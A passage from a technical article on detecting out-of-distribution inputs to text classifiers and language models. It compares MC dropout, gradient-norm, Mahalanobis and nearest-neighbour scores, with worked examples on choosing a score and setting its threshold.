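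The conditions limit how far the result applies to text. The matrix $A$ must have no zero entries in the final region of any pass. Ulmer and Cinà expect this to hold often for ReLU networks, though about 6.3% of the plotted points in one of their examples violated it. The input must also have a feature that can grow without limit, but a text consists of word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. BERT and RoBERTa use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, along with attention and layer normalisation, and none of these is piecewise linear. Ulmer and Cinà leave discrete inputs and GELU to future work. The paper therefore offers a plausible mechanism for confident agreement in text encoders but does not prove that it happens.

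The theorem does not cover gradient norms, but their last-layer formulas suggest that they would do no better in the same limit. As one class's probability approaches 1, the logits grow without limit, which can happen only if the features do too. GradNorm therefore also grows without limit, so the most distant inputs look the most like ID data. Because $1 - \text{MSP}$ shrinks exponentially while the features grow only linearly, the predicted-class norm goes to zero, which also indicates ID data.

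The sign of this failure is an OOD text with an MSP near 1 and a mutual information near 0. Running more passes won't help if they keep returning the same answer. To estimate how common this is, a team can count the texts in a known OOD set on which all the passes choose the same class and the average MSP is above the ID median. If these texts make up a large share of the set, the team should measure the spread of the logits or embeddings across passes before running more of them. Disagreement can still be visible there when it no longer shows in the probabilities, as in the example with gaps of 11 and 6.

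## Using the scores with large language models

Both kinds of score are hard to use with large language models. MC dropout needs a model that has learned to work with units missing, but many recent models were trained without dropout. Gradient-norm scores need a target to compute the loss, and a model that generates free text has no fixed set of classes to choose one from.

Defining OOD is also harder for large language models. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) points out that their training data are often secret, extremely broad and spread over several phases. A recipe is unlikely to be new to such a model, but it is still outside the scope of a news classifier built on it. In practice, "in-distribution" therefore has to mean the fine-tuning data or the inputs the application should receive.

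### A large model as a classifier

There are two common ways to turn a large language model into a classifier. The first is to give it a new output layer with one row per class and fine-tune it. The feature vector $h$ then usually comes from the last token, because these models process text from left to right, and all the earlier formulas still apply. The second is to keep the original output layer, prompt the model for a label, and compare the probabilities of the label words.

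When a language model classifies text by predicting label words, GradNorm should use only the logits of those words. The output factor hardly changed when a few of 150 classes shared the probability, and it is even less sensitive over a whole vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens, $V/(2C)$ is still 0.99 when a thousand of them share the probability evenly, so the score would depend almost entirely on the size of the features.

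However, restricting the softmax to the label words discards the probability assigned to all other words. If "politics", "sport" and "business" have probabilities of 0.018, 0.001 and 0.001, rescaling turns them into 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The classifier looks confident, although the model assigned 98% of its probability to other words. Their total probability is easy to compute and worth testing as a separate score.

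### Models trained without dropout

BERT had a dropout rate of 0.1, but many later models have no dropout. According to *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025), the LLaMA family has no dropout layers. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) excluded MC dropout from their experiments because none of their four models (two Llama models, OLMo and Phi-4) had been trained with dropout. Overfitting is less of a danger when a model sees each text only once, and *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) argues for omitting dropout from such training.

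An MC dropout script may still run without an error on a large language model that has no dropout layers. Every pass then gives the same output, so every text has a mutual information of zero.

Adding dropout at test time makes the passes differ, but it also makes the predictions worse. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, randomly dropping 1% of the higher feed-forward layers' outputs reduced accuracy on CSQA, a set of common-sense questions, from 70.11% to 67.50%. Adding small random amounts to the activations instead gave 70.83%, although the model had not been trained with that noise either. The paper suggests this is because dropout can remove an important unit completely, while noise only disturbs information.

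The earlier variance formula implies that a logit varies more under dropout when one unit contributes most of it. Suppose 100 units each contribute 0.1 to a logit, for a total of 10. At a dropout rate of 1%, the logit's standard deviation is 0.10. If one unit contributes 9 and the other 99 share the remaining 1, the standard deviation is 0.90. Unlike ordinary training, training with dropout discourages the second arrangement, because the loss tends to rise whenever the important unit is missing.

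Lower accuracy doesn't rule out MC dropout as a detector, since the label can come from an ordinary pass without dropout. But Gal and Ghahramani's Bayesian argument no longer applies, because the network wasn't trained with dropout. The spread now measures how much the network's outputs vary when random units are dropped, and only a test can show whether they vary more for OOD texts than for ID texts. The result may also depend on where dropout is applied. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026) notes that most earlier work did not separate dropout in attention from dropout in the feed-forward layers.

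### Dropout in small adapters

Fine-tuning offers a way to bring dropout back. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each pretrained weight matrix $M$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, that add a correction to its output. Dropout can act on the correction alone:

$$y = Mx + s\,BA\,(m \odot x)$$

Here $m$ is a random mask, rescaled as usual, and $s$ is a fixed constant. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of the number in $M$. The adapter is trained with such masks throughout, so leaving them on at test time matches its training conditions. The masks do not remove any units from the frozen path.

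The drawback is that the passes differ only as much as the adapter affects the output. Suppose a sports story and a recipe both get a gap of 4.5 between their top two label words. The frozen model supplies 0.5 of the story's gap and the adapter supplies 4, while for the recipe the frozen model supplies 4 and the adapter 0.5. If the adapter's share has a standard deviation of 10% across passes, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.4 for the story and 0.05 for the recipe. A change of one standard deviation either way puts the story's probability between 0.984 and 0.993, but the recipe's stays at about 0.989. The recipe's prediction looks more stable because fine-tuning had little effect on it.

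Adapter dropout therefore measures uncertainty about what the model learned in fine-tuning, and may miss an OOD text that the frozen model labels confidently. It also requires the adapter to remain separate, but some teams add $BA$ to $M$ before deployment to save computation, which removes the branch where dropout is applied.

Results on shifted data can be misleading about OOD detection if they report calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. Suppose a classifier gives every text a confidence of 90% and is 90% accurate on both its old source and a new one. Its calibration is perfect, but MSP separates the two sources with an AUROC of only 50%. If it instead gives every ID text a confidence of 99% and every OOD text 95%, but gets half the OOD texts wrong, its calibration on the OOD texts is very poor, yet the AUROC is 100%. Calibration also requires a correct label,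 and none of the publisher's three classes is correct for a recipe.

### When each pass writes a sentence

With a generative model, each dropout pass can produce a different sentence. Once two passes differ in a word, they are predicting the next word of different texts, so averaging their probabilities word by word makes no sense.

One solution is to have the model write one answer without dropout, compute the probability of that answer in each dropout pass, and measure how much the probability varies. The other is to let every pass write its own answer and compare the answers. Hofmann and colleagues cite an early study by Xiao and colleagues (2020), who used a transformer trained with dropout to study OOD inputs in translation.

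The simplest comparison is word overlap, averaged over all pairs of answers (45 pairs for ten passes). It exaggerates disagreement when the answers are paraphrases, such as "MPs delayed the vote" and "Parliament postponed its decision". Semantic entropy, a common baseline in recent work, groups answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. If seven of ten answers mean one thing and three mean another, the semantic entropy is 0.611. If all ten are worded differently, treating each as a separate outcome would give 2.303.

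Semantic entropy usually compares answers sampled at random from the model's word probabilities, so it needs no dropout. However, it then reflects more than how unfamiliar a request is. A request for a summary has many good answers, and sampling can produce different ones even when the request is familiar. Using the most probable word at every step of each dropout pass removes this randomness, so that only the dropout masks cause the answers to vary.

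As with classifiers, all the dropout passes can agree on an unfamiliar input. Hofmann and colleagues describe a known failure in which a summariser trained on BBC articles writes "All images are copyrighted" when given CNN articles. If every pass produces this sentence, the disagreement is zero.

### Gradient scores without a classifier head

To compute a gradient score for generated text, one still has to choose a quantity to differentiate. Several recent papers propose one, but only Grünefeld and colleagues use the gradient's norm as the score.

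| Quantity | Proposed in | Difficulty if the norm is the score |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log probability of the model's own answer | *GRADE* | Largely follows the model's confidence |
| Entropy of the next token, before any answer | *GRADE* | Gradient is zero when all tokens are equally likely |
| Negative log probability of a fixed reply, such as "Sure" | *Grad Detect* | Depends on how well the reply suits the question |
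| Average probability of the answer's tokens | Grünefeld and colleagues | Can be small for improbable tokens as well as probable ones |

The second difficulty is that a completely undecided model would get the same score as a completely certain one. The slope of the entropy $H$ with respect to the logit of token $k$ is $-p_k(\log p_k + H)$. For an even distribution, $\log p_k = -H$ for every token, so all the slopes are zero, as they are when the model is completely certain.

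Grünefeld and colleagues derive their score from the question that MC dropout answers by sampling, namely how much the prediction would vary if the weights were slightly different. For small changes, this depends on the gradient $g$ of the probability $p$ and on the covariance $\Sigma$ of the plausible weights:

$$\mathrm{Var}(p) \approx g^\top \Sigma\, g = \sigma^2\|g\|^2 \quad \text{if } \Sigma = \sigma^2 I$$

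The last step assumes that every weight is equally uncertain and independent of the others. If dropout masks individual weights $w_i$ at rate $r$, the same approximation instead gives $\frac{r}{1-r}\sum_i g_i^2 w_i^2$, so larger weights count for more. The gradient norm can replace dropout sampling in a model without dropout, but it doesn't estimate the same variance.

To support their assumption that all weights are equally uncertain, Grünefeld and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, on 20 Newsgroups. The simple gradient norm, which relies on this assumption, ranked texts almost exactly as a score using a covariance estimated from all the subject groups did, with a rank correlation of 0.979. Scores using covariances estimated from just one group matched that ranking less closely, at 0.920 to 0.962. This favours the simple norm when the training data are unavailable.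 A team that still has its fine-tuning data can use them to estimate the covariance instead.

For a single token, the earlier formula for the predicted-class gradient gives

$$\|\nabla p\|^2 = p^2(1-p)^2\,\|\bar g\|^2$$

where $\|\bar g\|$ is again the part that doesn't come from confidence. Without it, tokens with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 would get the same score, and a token with a probability of 0.5 would get a higher one. This is a poor property for an OOD score, since unfamiliar input may make every word improbable.

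Answer length also affects the score, which uses the average of the gradients for all the answer's tokens. If ten gradients each have a squared norm of 4 and are at right angles to one another, their average has a squared norm of only 0.4, compared with 4 if they all point the same way. Longer answers can therefore look more certain simply because their gradients partly cancel.

Grünefeld and colleagues tested whether the gradient norm could predict correct answers to factual questions (TriviaQA) and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The table gives AUROC averaged over their four models. P(True) is a score obtained by asking the model whether its own answer is true.

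| Score | TriviaQA (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 52 | 55 |
| $p(1-p)$, averaged over tokens | 60 | 60 |
| Both combined | 61 | 63 |
| Semantic entropy | 55 | 54 |
| P(True) | 69 | 55 |

The gradient norm alone performed close to chance on both datasets. The combined score was best on TruthfulQA, but token probabilities, which don't require a backward pass, provided most of that result. The relationship between the norm and correctness also sometimes reversed between models, so a threshold set for one model can't be reused for another.

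Grünefeld and colleagues chose not to test the score on OOD detection. They argue that uncertainty about the weights is different from distance to the training data, because a linear classifier can be certain about an input far from its boundary even if that input is unfamiliar. The argument is sound, but it gives anyone who needs an OOD detector a reason to doubt the score.

### From the gradient's size to its structure

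Two other papers from 2026 report better results from ignoring the gradient's overall size and training a detector on labelled examples. Both use the second weight matrix in each feed-forward block, which turns the block's internal features into its output.

*GRADE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many independent directions the gradient spans in each layer, relative to the layer's activations, and trains a small classifier on these ratios. On the Natural Questions dataset, the version based on next-token entropy predicted with an AUROC of 88.8% whether Llama 3.1 8B could answer a question. A detector trained on the model's hidden states reached 79.3%, and the entropy of the output reached 64.3%. On TriviaQA, the hidden-state detector did better, with 85.5% compared with 77.4% for the version of GRADE based on the model's own answer.

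In *Grad Detect*, Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026) use fixed replies so that every question has the same target. They average the gradients separately for questions that the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or declined to answer. A small network then classifies a new question from the angles between its gradient and these averages. Kamat and colleagues discard the gradient's size because it varies with text length and vocabulary. Across eleven models, the method's AUROC for separating correct from incorrect TriviaQA answers was 81% to 86%, compared with 73% to 79% for MSP.

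MSP was not trained on labelled examples, so a detector trained on the last layer's activations is a fairer comparison. That detector reached only 69% to 77%, which suggests that gradients add useful information, although it used one layer and *Grad Detect* used them all. Kamat and colleagues say that the last five layers hold over 97% of the useful signal. But the first five layers alone kept 96% to 97% of the accuracy, so the signal seems to be repeated throughout the network rather than concentrated at the end.

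These results are not OOD detection rates, because a model can give wrong answers to familiar kinds of questions, which are not OOD inputs. There is still little direct evidence on gradient norms for OOD inputs to generative models.

### Detectors for generated text

Hofmann and colleagues note that many OOD detectors assume a classifier, and they designed AP-OOD for models without one. A common alternative averages the vectors of all the tokens in a text and measures the Mahalanobis distance from the average training text. But averaging can hide differences. If ID texts contain the token vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and OOD texts contain (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both average to (0, 0). AP-OOD can tell the two apart because it learns which tokens to weight more heavily before combining them.

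They compared it with two scores taken from the model's output, perplexity and a version of predictive entropy for generated text. Perplexity is high when the model gives the words of a text low probabilities. The table shows average AUROC for a summariser trained on BBC articles, an English–French translator, and Pythia-160M, a small general language model. The two distance-based methods use the vectors of the input text.

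| Score | Summarisation (%) | Translation (%) | Pythia-160M (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 63.75 | 72.25 | 77.59 |
| Entropy | 79.30 | 69.05 | not tested |
| Mahalanobis distance | 88.44 | 70.96 | 67.81 |
| AP-OOD | 98.91 | 74.81 | 86.67 |

AP-OOD was best on all three tasks, by a wide margin in summarisation. Perplexity scored 41.65% on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, worse than chance. Stock sentences like the one about copyright may be part of the reason, since a model can give them high probabilities whatever the article says. Hofmann and colleagues instead emphasise that an article has many valid summaries, so uncertainty about the output is a weaker sign of whether the input is familiar. In translation, where the source sentence restricts the output more, perplexity was competitive with the Mahalanobis distance.

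These experiments don't include MC dropout or a gradient norm, so they can't show how either would compare with AP-OOD. AP-OOD also has a data advantage, since it trains on the vectors of 100,000 ID texts.

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies OOD detection to language model safety. It uses about 40,000 harmless prompts as ID data and flags prompts whose sentence embeddings are unusual. On one collection of offensive posts, its detector caught 95% of the harmful texts while wrongly flagging 2.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method. But the harmless prompts came from instruction datasets and the harmful texts from a separate benchmark, so the detector may partly have learned to tell instructions from social media posts. A dropout or gradient score tested on the same data could also benefit from this difference. A better test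 would use harmless posts from the same source as the offensive ones.

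## Choosing a score and setting its threshold

Which scores a team can use depends on whether it has only the classifier's outputs, the outputs and weights, or the training texts as well. The team should first test the scores that need the least compute, and keep one that needs more only if that score detects more OOD texts under the shifts the team expects. If the team still has the training texts, it should also test a detector that compares new texts with them, because such detectors have usually beaten both MC dropout and gradient norms on text.

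### Start from what is available

Each row of the table adds to the options in the rows above it.

| What the team has | Scores to test |
|---|---|
| Class probabilities | MSP, entropy |
| Logits | Energy |
| The feature vector of each text | Last-layer GradNorm |
| The weights, in software that can run the model | MC dropout, BLOOD |
| The training texts | Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours, ViM |
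| Control over training | Ensembles, SNGP |

The team can start with MSP, entropy and energy, which all come from one ordinary forward pass. Last-layer GradNorm comes next because the only other input it needs is the feature vector. MC dropout follows because it multiplies the computation. Each new score has to outperform the best of the earlier ones, not just MSP, because entropy or energy may provide the same gain without extra passes.

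If a hosted classifier returns only probabilities, a separate model can supply the feature vectors needed to compare an input with the training texts. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, use a separate model in this way for requests to dialogue systems. They turn the training requests into vectors with MiniLM, a small embedding model, then learn boundaries around clusters of these vectors and reject any request whose vector falls outside them. They report that this method outperformed the ones they compared it with on three public datasets.

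### Detectors that store training features

To use the Mahalanobis distance, a team first runs the training texts through the classifier. It stores the average feature vector $\mu_k$ of each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the features vary around these averages. As *ReMaD* (2026) explains, the standard version uses one matrix for all the classes. The score for a new text with feature vector $h$ is the squared distance to the nearest class average:

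$$M = \min_k\,(h-\mu_k)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_k)$$

A high value suggests an OOD text. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to directions in which the training texts vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. A text 2 units from the class average along the first feature scores $2^2/4 = 1$, while one 2 units away along the second scores $2^2/0.25 = 16$.

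*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) also describes a variant called Mahalanobis++, which scales every feature vector to length 1 before computing the averages and distances, so the vector's original length doesn't affect the score. It may be worth testing on sentiment data, where feature vector length probably worsened GradNorm's results.

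A nearest-neighbour detector (KNN) stores the feature vector of every training text and measures the distance from the new text to the $k$-th closest one. *ReMaD* warns that this can become resource-intensive with large datasets, but a typical text classifier has too few training texts for that to matter. The headline classifier of Baran and colleagues, for example, had 66,223. Their vectors take up about 200 megabytes, and comparing a new text with all of them takes about 0.1 billion operations, whereas a RoBERTa forward pass on 128 word pieces takes 22 billion. With ten million training texts, the vectors would take up 31 gigabytes and the comparison would take 15 billion operations.

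ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines features with logits. It finds the directions in which the training features vary most, then measures the length $r$ of the part of a new text's feature vector that lies outside them. The score is $\alpha r + E$, where $E$ is the energy and $\alpha$ is a constant that puts $r$ on the same scale as the logits. Unusual features can therefore raise a text's score even if the classifier is confident.

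### How far these detectors lead

In tests by Jelenić and colleagues on eight datasets, the Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 92.5% with RoBERTa, 9.0 points above energy and 12.5 points above MC dropout. With ELECTRA, it averaged 90.0%, 8.0 points above energy and 8.5 points above MC dropout.

The Mahalanobis distance beat MC dropout in all 16 cases. Its largest lead was on patents with RoBERTa (97.4% against 74.3%), and its smallest was about one point on TREC questions. The large lead is probably because an ambiguous patent gets an uncertain prediction, though its features can still be close to those of the training patents.

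Baran and colleagues tested nearest neighbours and ViM on the same classifiers as GradNorm. Each row of the table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over six pairs of ID and OOD data.

| Test | MSP | GradNorm | Energy | Nearest neighbours | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines against other texts | 86.7 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 94.7 | 91.1 |
| Newsgroups against other newsgroups | 93.0 | 95.2 | 95.7 | 96.6 | 98.1 |
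| Sentiment data from a new source | 81.9 | 72.2 | 81.3 | 92.3 | 91.2 |

The nearest-neighbour score beat MSP, GradNorm and energy on all 18 pairs. Its lead was largest on the sentiment data, where class probabilities should largely fail to detect the background shift. The feature vectors apparently still contain information about the source, though the output layer makes little use of it.

### Where they lose

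ViM did badly when the classifier was trained on short texts and the OOD texts were long, and Baran and colleagues suspect that text length is the cause. With headlines as ID data and IMDB film reviews as OOD data, ViM accepted 86.5% of the reviews at the usual threshold (FPR95), compared with 19.6% for MSP and 0.2% for nearest neighbours. With SST-2 as ID data, nearest neighbours accepted 88.3% of the IMDB reviews and MSP accepted 77.7%, although nearest neighbours had the higher AUROC.

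The Mahalanobis distance also had a much smaller lead when the new classes were close to the known ones. Jelenić and colleagues found that it beat MSP by only 2.6 points with RoBERTa and 1.1 with ELECTRA when 20 Newsgroups was split into even- and odd-numbered groups. With ELECTRA, it scored below MSP both with SST sentences as ID data and Yelp reviews as OOD data (39.3% to 43.0%) and on the two-class version of the Amazon reviews (93.2% to 96.2%).

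How the scores compare also depends on the encoder. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (Colombo, Gomes and colleagues, 2022) compared scores over several encoders, training seeds and stages of fine-tuning. With BERT, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 95.9%, compared with 89.7% for energy and 89.6% for MSP. With RoBERTa, the three were nearly equal, at 91.7% for Mahalanobis and energy and 91.4% for MSP.

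TRUSTED averages a text's vectors over all the layers, then projects this average and those of the training texts onto many random directions. For each direction, it finds the share of training texts on either side of the new text and keeps the smaller share, which is near one half for a text in the middle of the training data and near zero for one at the edge. In its developers' tests, TRUSTED had an average AUROC of 97.0% over the three encoders, compared with 93.8% for the Mahalanobis distance, but it also needs the training texts.

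The Mahalanobis distance requires enough training texts to estimate $\Sigma$. Some versions use a separate matrix for each class. With RoBERTa-base's 768 features, such a matrix can't be inverted if its class has fewer than 769 texts. Baran and colleagues trained their politics classifier on 1,959 texts in four classes, enough for one shared matrix but not for four separate ones. Nearest-neighbour scores have a different problem, which *CORE* (2026) describes in work on images. In spaces with many dimensions, a few stored points can be the nearest neighbours of a large share of all inputs, which makes some OOD inputs look close to the training data.

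### Newer results on text

Results from 2025 and 2026 support using stored features in some settings but show that the ranking does not always hold. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes experiments with LLaMA models in which a simple cosine-distance detector was highly effective.

By contrast, Ganguly and colleagues got poor results when they applied nearest neighbours to text embeddings to detect harmful content. On six toxicity test sets, AUROC was between 77% and 84%, but FPR95 was between 81% and 94%. In the rest of their comparison, AUROC ranged from 22% to 67%. These results show that storing training vectors doesn't guarantee a good detector. They don't contradict the results of Baran and colleagues, because Ganguly and colleagues used general embeddings rather than the features of a classifier fine-tuned on the ID data.

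In *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) make the best recent case for MC dropout. They trained a multilingual BERT model to separate simple sentences from complex ones, then let it abstain on the sentences with the highest uncertainty scores. On data like the training data, no score was clearly best. Abstaining on the 10% of sentences with the lowest MSP raised F1 from 0.81 to 0.85. On new sources and languages, all the gains were smaller. The distance-based scores varied a lot and sometimes lowered F1, while averaged MSP and entropy from 20 dropout passes remained comparatively strong.

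This experiment measures whether a score finds the classifier's mistakes, which may not be the OOD texts. Before comparing scores, the team has to decide whether it wants to find unfamiliar texts or mistakes. For finding mistakes on shifted data, MC dropout is worth testing even when the Mahalanobis distance is available. In the same experiment, the dropout scores took 21.1 seconds per test fold, compared with 5.8 for the Mahalanobis distance and 1.6 for MSP.

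### Options without the training texts

Jelenić and colleagues point out that many publicly shared models come with few details of their training. A team using such a model may not have access to the original training texts. It can instead collect a few thousand ordinary texts from its own application, use the model's predicted labels as classes, and compute the Mahalanobis distance from those. Some of these texts will be OOD, so someone should check a sample first.

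If that isn't possible, the team can use BLOOD, which needs only the model's weights. BLOOD beat the energy score with ELECTRA but not with RoBERTa, so the team should test it on their own encoder. It also detected the shift from SST to Yelp better than the other scores did, though still poorly.

An ensemble of five models did much worse than the Mahalanobis distance in the eight-dataset test, despite the computation needed to train and run them all. Some ensembles need less computation. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which presents a software library, trained three classifiers on top of one shared BERT encoder for sentiment analysis. They had an AUROC of 74.8%, compared with 72.2% for MC dropout. Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, remove different attention heads from copies of one model and merge the copies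 into a single network. They report uncertainty estimates as good as those of a full ensemble, at close to the speed of one model.

MC dropout is still a reasonable choice when the team has the model's weights but no suitable ID texts to store, the model was trained with dropout, and traffic is light enough to run several passes per input. It is also worth testing on small networks without pretraining, where it has helped more than with BERT.

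Last-layer GradNorm takes so little compute that it can be tested whenever the feature vector is available. It is a reasonable choice for a topic classifier if it beats energy on unfamiliar topics. If texts may also come from new sources, its poor results on sentiment data are a reason to avoid it unless it does well in a test on those sources. The predicted-class norm followed MSP so closely that there is little reason to compute a gradient through the whole network for a text classifier.

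### A fair test

All the scores being compared should come from the same model checkpoint. Colombo and colleagues saved each model at several points between 1,000 and 20,000 steps of fine-tuning. Longer training generally made OOD detection worse, even though the models had converged by 3,000 steps and showed no sign of overfitting. A comparison between MSP from one checkpoint and MC dropout from another could therefore reflect the difference in training time.

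If the team retrains its classifier regularly, it should test several training seeds and compare the scores within each seed. Suppose energy has AUROCs of 84, 78, 88, 81 and 86% on five seeds, and MC dropout has 85, 79.5, 88.5, 82.5 and 87%. MC dropout is better on every seed, by an average of 1.1 points, and the differences have a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. This gain would look like noise if the team compared only the averages, because each score has a standard deviation of about 4 points across seeds. The team can then decide whether 1.1 points justify the extra passes. For a single model that won't change, the team can resample the test texts many times and measure how much the difference varies.

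The test needs separate sets for semantic and background shift, because an average over both can hide a failure on one. For semantic shift, the publisher could use recipes and weather reports. It should also leave one known class, such as hockey, out of training and use it as OOD data, since new topics are often close to old ones. For background shift, it could use political, business and sports stories from another newspaper. If the classifier labels these stories correctly, the publisher may prefer the detector to accept them.

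A difference in text length can make a test too easy, as with the headlines and the much longer IMDB reviews. A team can check for this by computing the AUROC of word count alone. If that AUROC is far from 50%, the team should repeat the test with ID and OOD texts of similar length.

The team must not use the OOD test data to choose the number of neighbours, the dropout rate, the layer or the norm. It can make these choices on one set of OOD texts and measure the result on another set with a different kind of shift. Using one set for both tends to favour the scores with the most settings to adjust.

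### Setting the threshold

The threshold should be set on ID texts that were not used in training, because the classifier tends to be more confident on its training texts. The team scores each text for uncertainty and sets the threshold so that 5% of the texts score above it. With 1,000 texts, the true share of ID texts above the threshold has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. With 200 texts, the standard error is 1.5 points, so the false-alarm rate could easily be a third higher or lower than planned.

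Suppose 200 of 10,000 messages are OOD. The threshold accepts 95% of the 9,800 ID messages and flags the other 490. The number of OOD messages it catches depends on the score. The table uses the FPR95 values that Baran and colleagues measured for the classifier trained on computer newsgroups, with politics posts as OOD data.

| Score | FPR95 (%) | OOD messages caught | OOD messages missed | All flags | Share of flags that are correct (%) |
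|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.9 | 88 | 112 | 578 | 15.2 |
| GradNorm | 31.0 | 138 | 62 | 628 | 22.0 |
| Energy | 20.9 | 158 | 42 | 648 | 24.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 17.3 | 165 | 35 | 655 | 25.2 |
| ViM | 7.2 | 186 | 14 | 676 | 27.5 |

ViM catches more than twice as many OOD messages as MSP, but nearly three quarters of its flags are false alarms. Even if a score caught all 200 OOD messages at this threshold, only 29% of its flags would be correct, because it would also flag 490 ID messages. If 2,000 of the 10,000 messages were OOD, 69% of the flags from the same MSP detector would be correct.

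A stricter rule for flagging reduces false alarms. A threshold that accepts 99% of ID messages flags only 98 of them. The number of OOD messages caught will also fall. The team can't predict from FPR95 by how much, so it has to measure this at the new threshold.

These figures also vary between training runs and between shifts. MSP's FPR95 had a standard deviation of 11.7 points over five seeds, so one standard deviation either side of the mean gives a range of 65 to 112 messages caught. If the 200 OOD messages were IMDB reviews and the classifier were the one trained on headlines, ViM would catch 27 of them and MSP would catch 161.

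When a missed OOD text is worse than a false alarm, a team can instead choose the threshold that catches 95% of a set of OOD examples. Colombo and colleagues define their false positive rate as the share of ID texts flagged at that threshold, so their figures are not comparable with the FPR95 values above. Their average for TRUSTED was 15.4%. In the example, that would mean catching 190 OOD messages and flagging about 1,509 ID ones. Other kinds of OOD text may have lower scores than the examples, so the threshold may catch less than 95% of them.

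False alarms matter less if a second check uses few resources. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025), a fast classifier passes uncertain requests and their most likely labels to a large language model, which chooses one of the labels or decides that the request is out of scope. The language model is trained only on known requests. Each request also appears in the training set a second time with a list of wrong labels, and the right answer for that copy is "out of scope".

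With MSP in the example, the language model would receive 578 of the 10,000 messages and could correct many of the 490 false alarms. The 112 OOD messages that MSP missed would never reach it. A team with a second check should therefore flag more than 5% of ID texts if it can check the extra messages.

Once the detector is running, the team also needs to label a random sample of the accepted messages, because reviewing only the flagged ones would never reveal those 112 OOD messages. In the example, MSP accepts 9,422 messages, so a sample of 500 would contain about six OOD messages.
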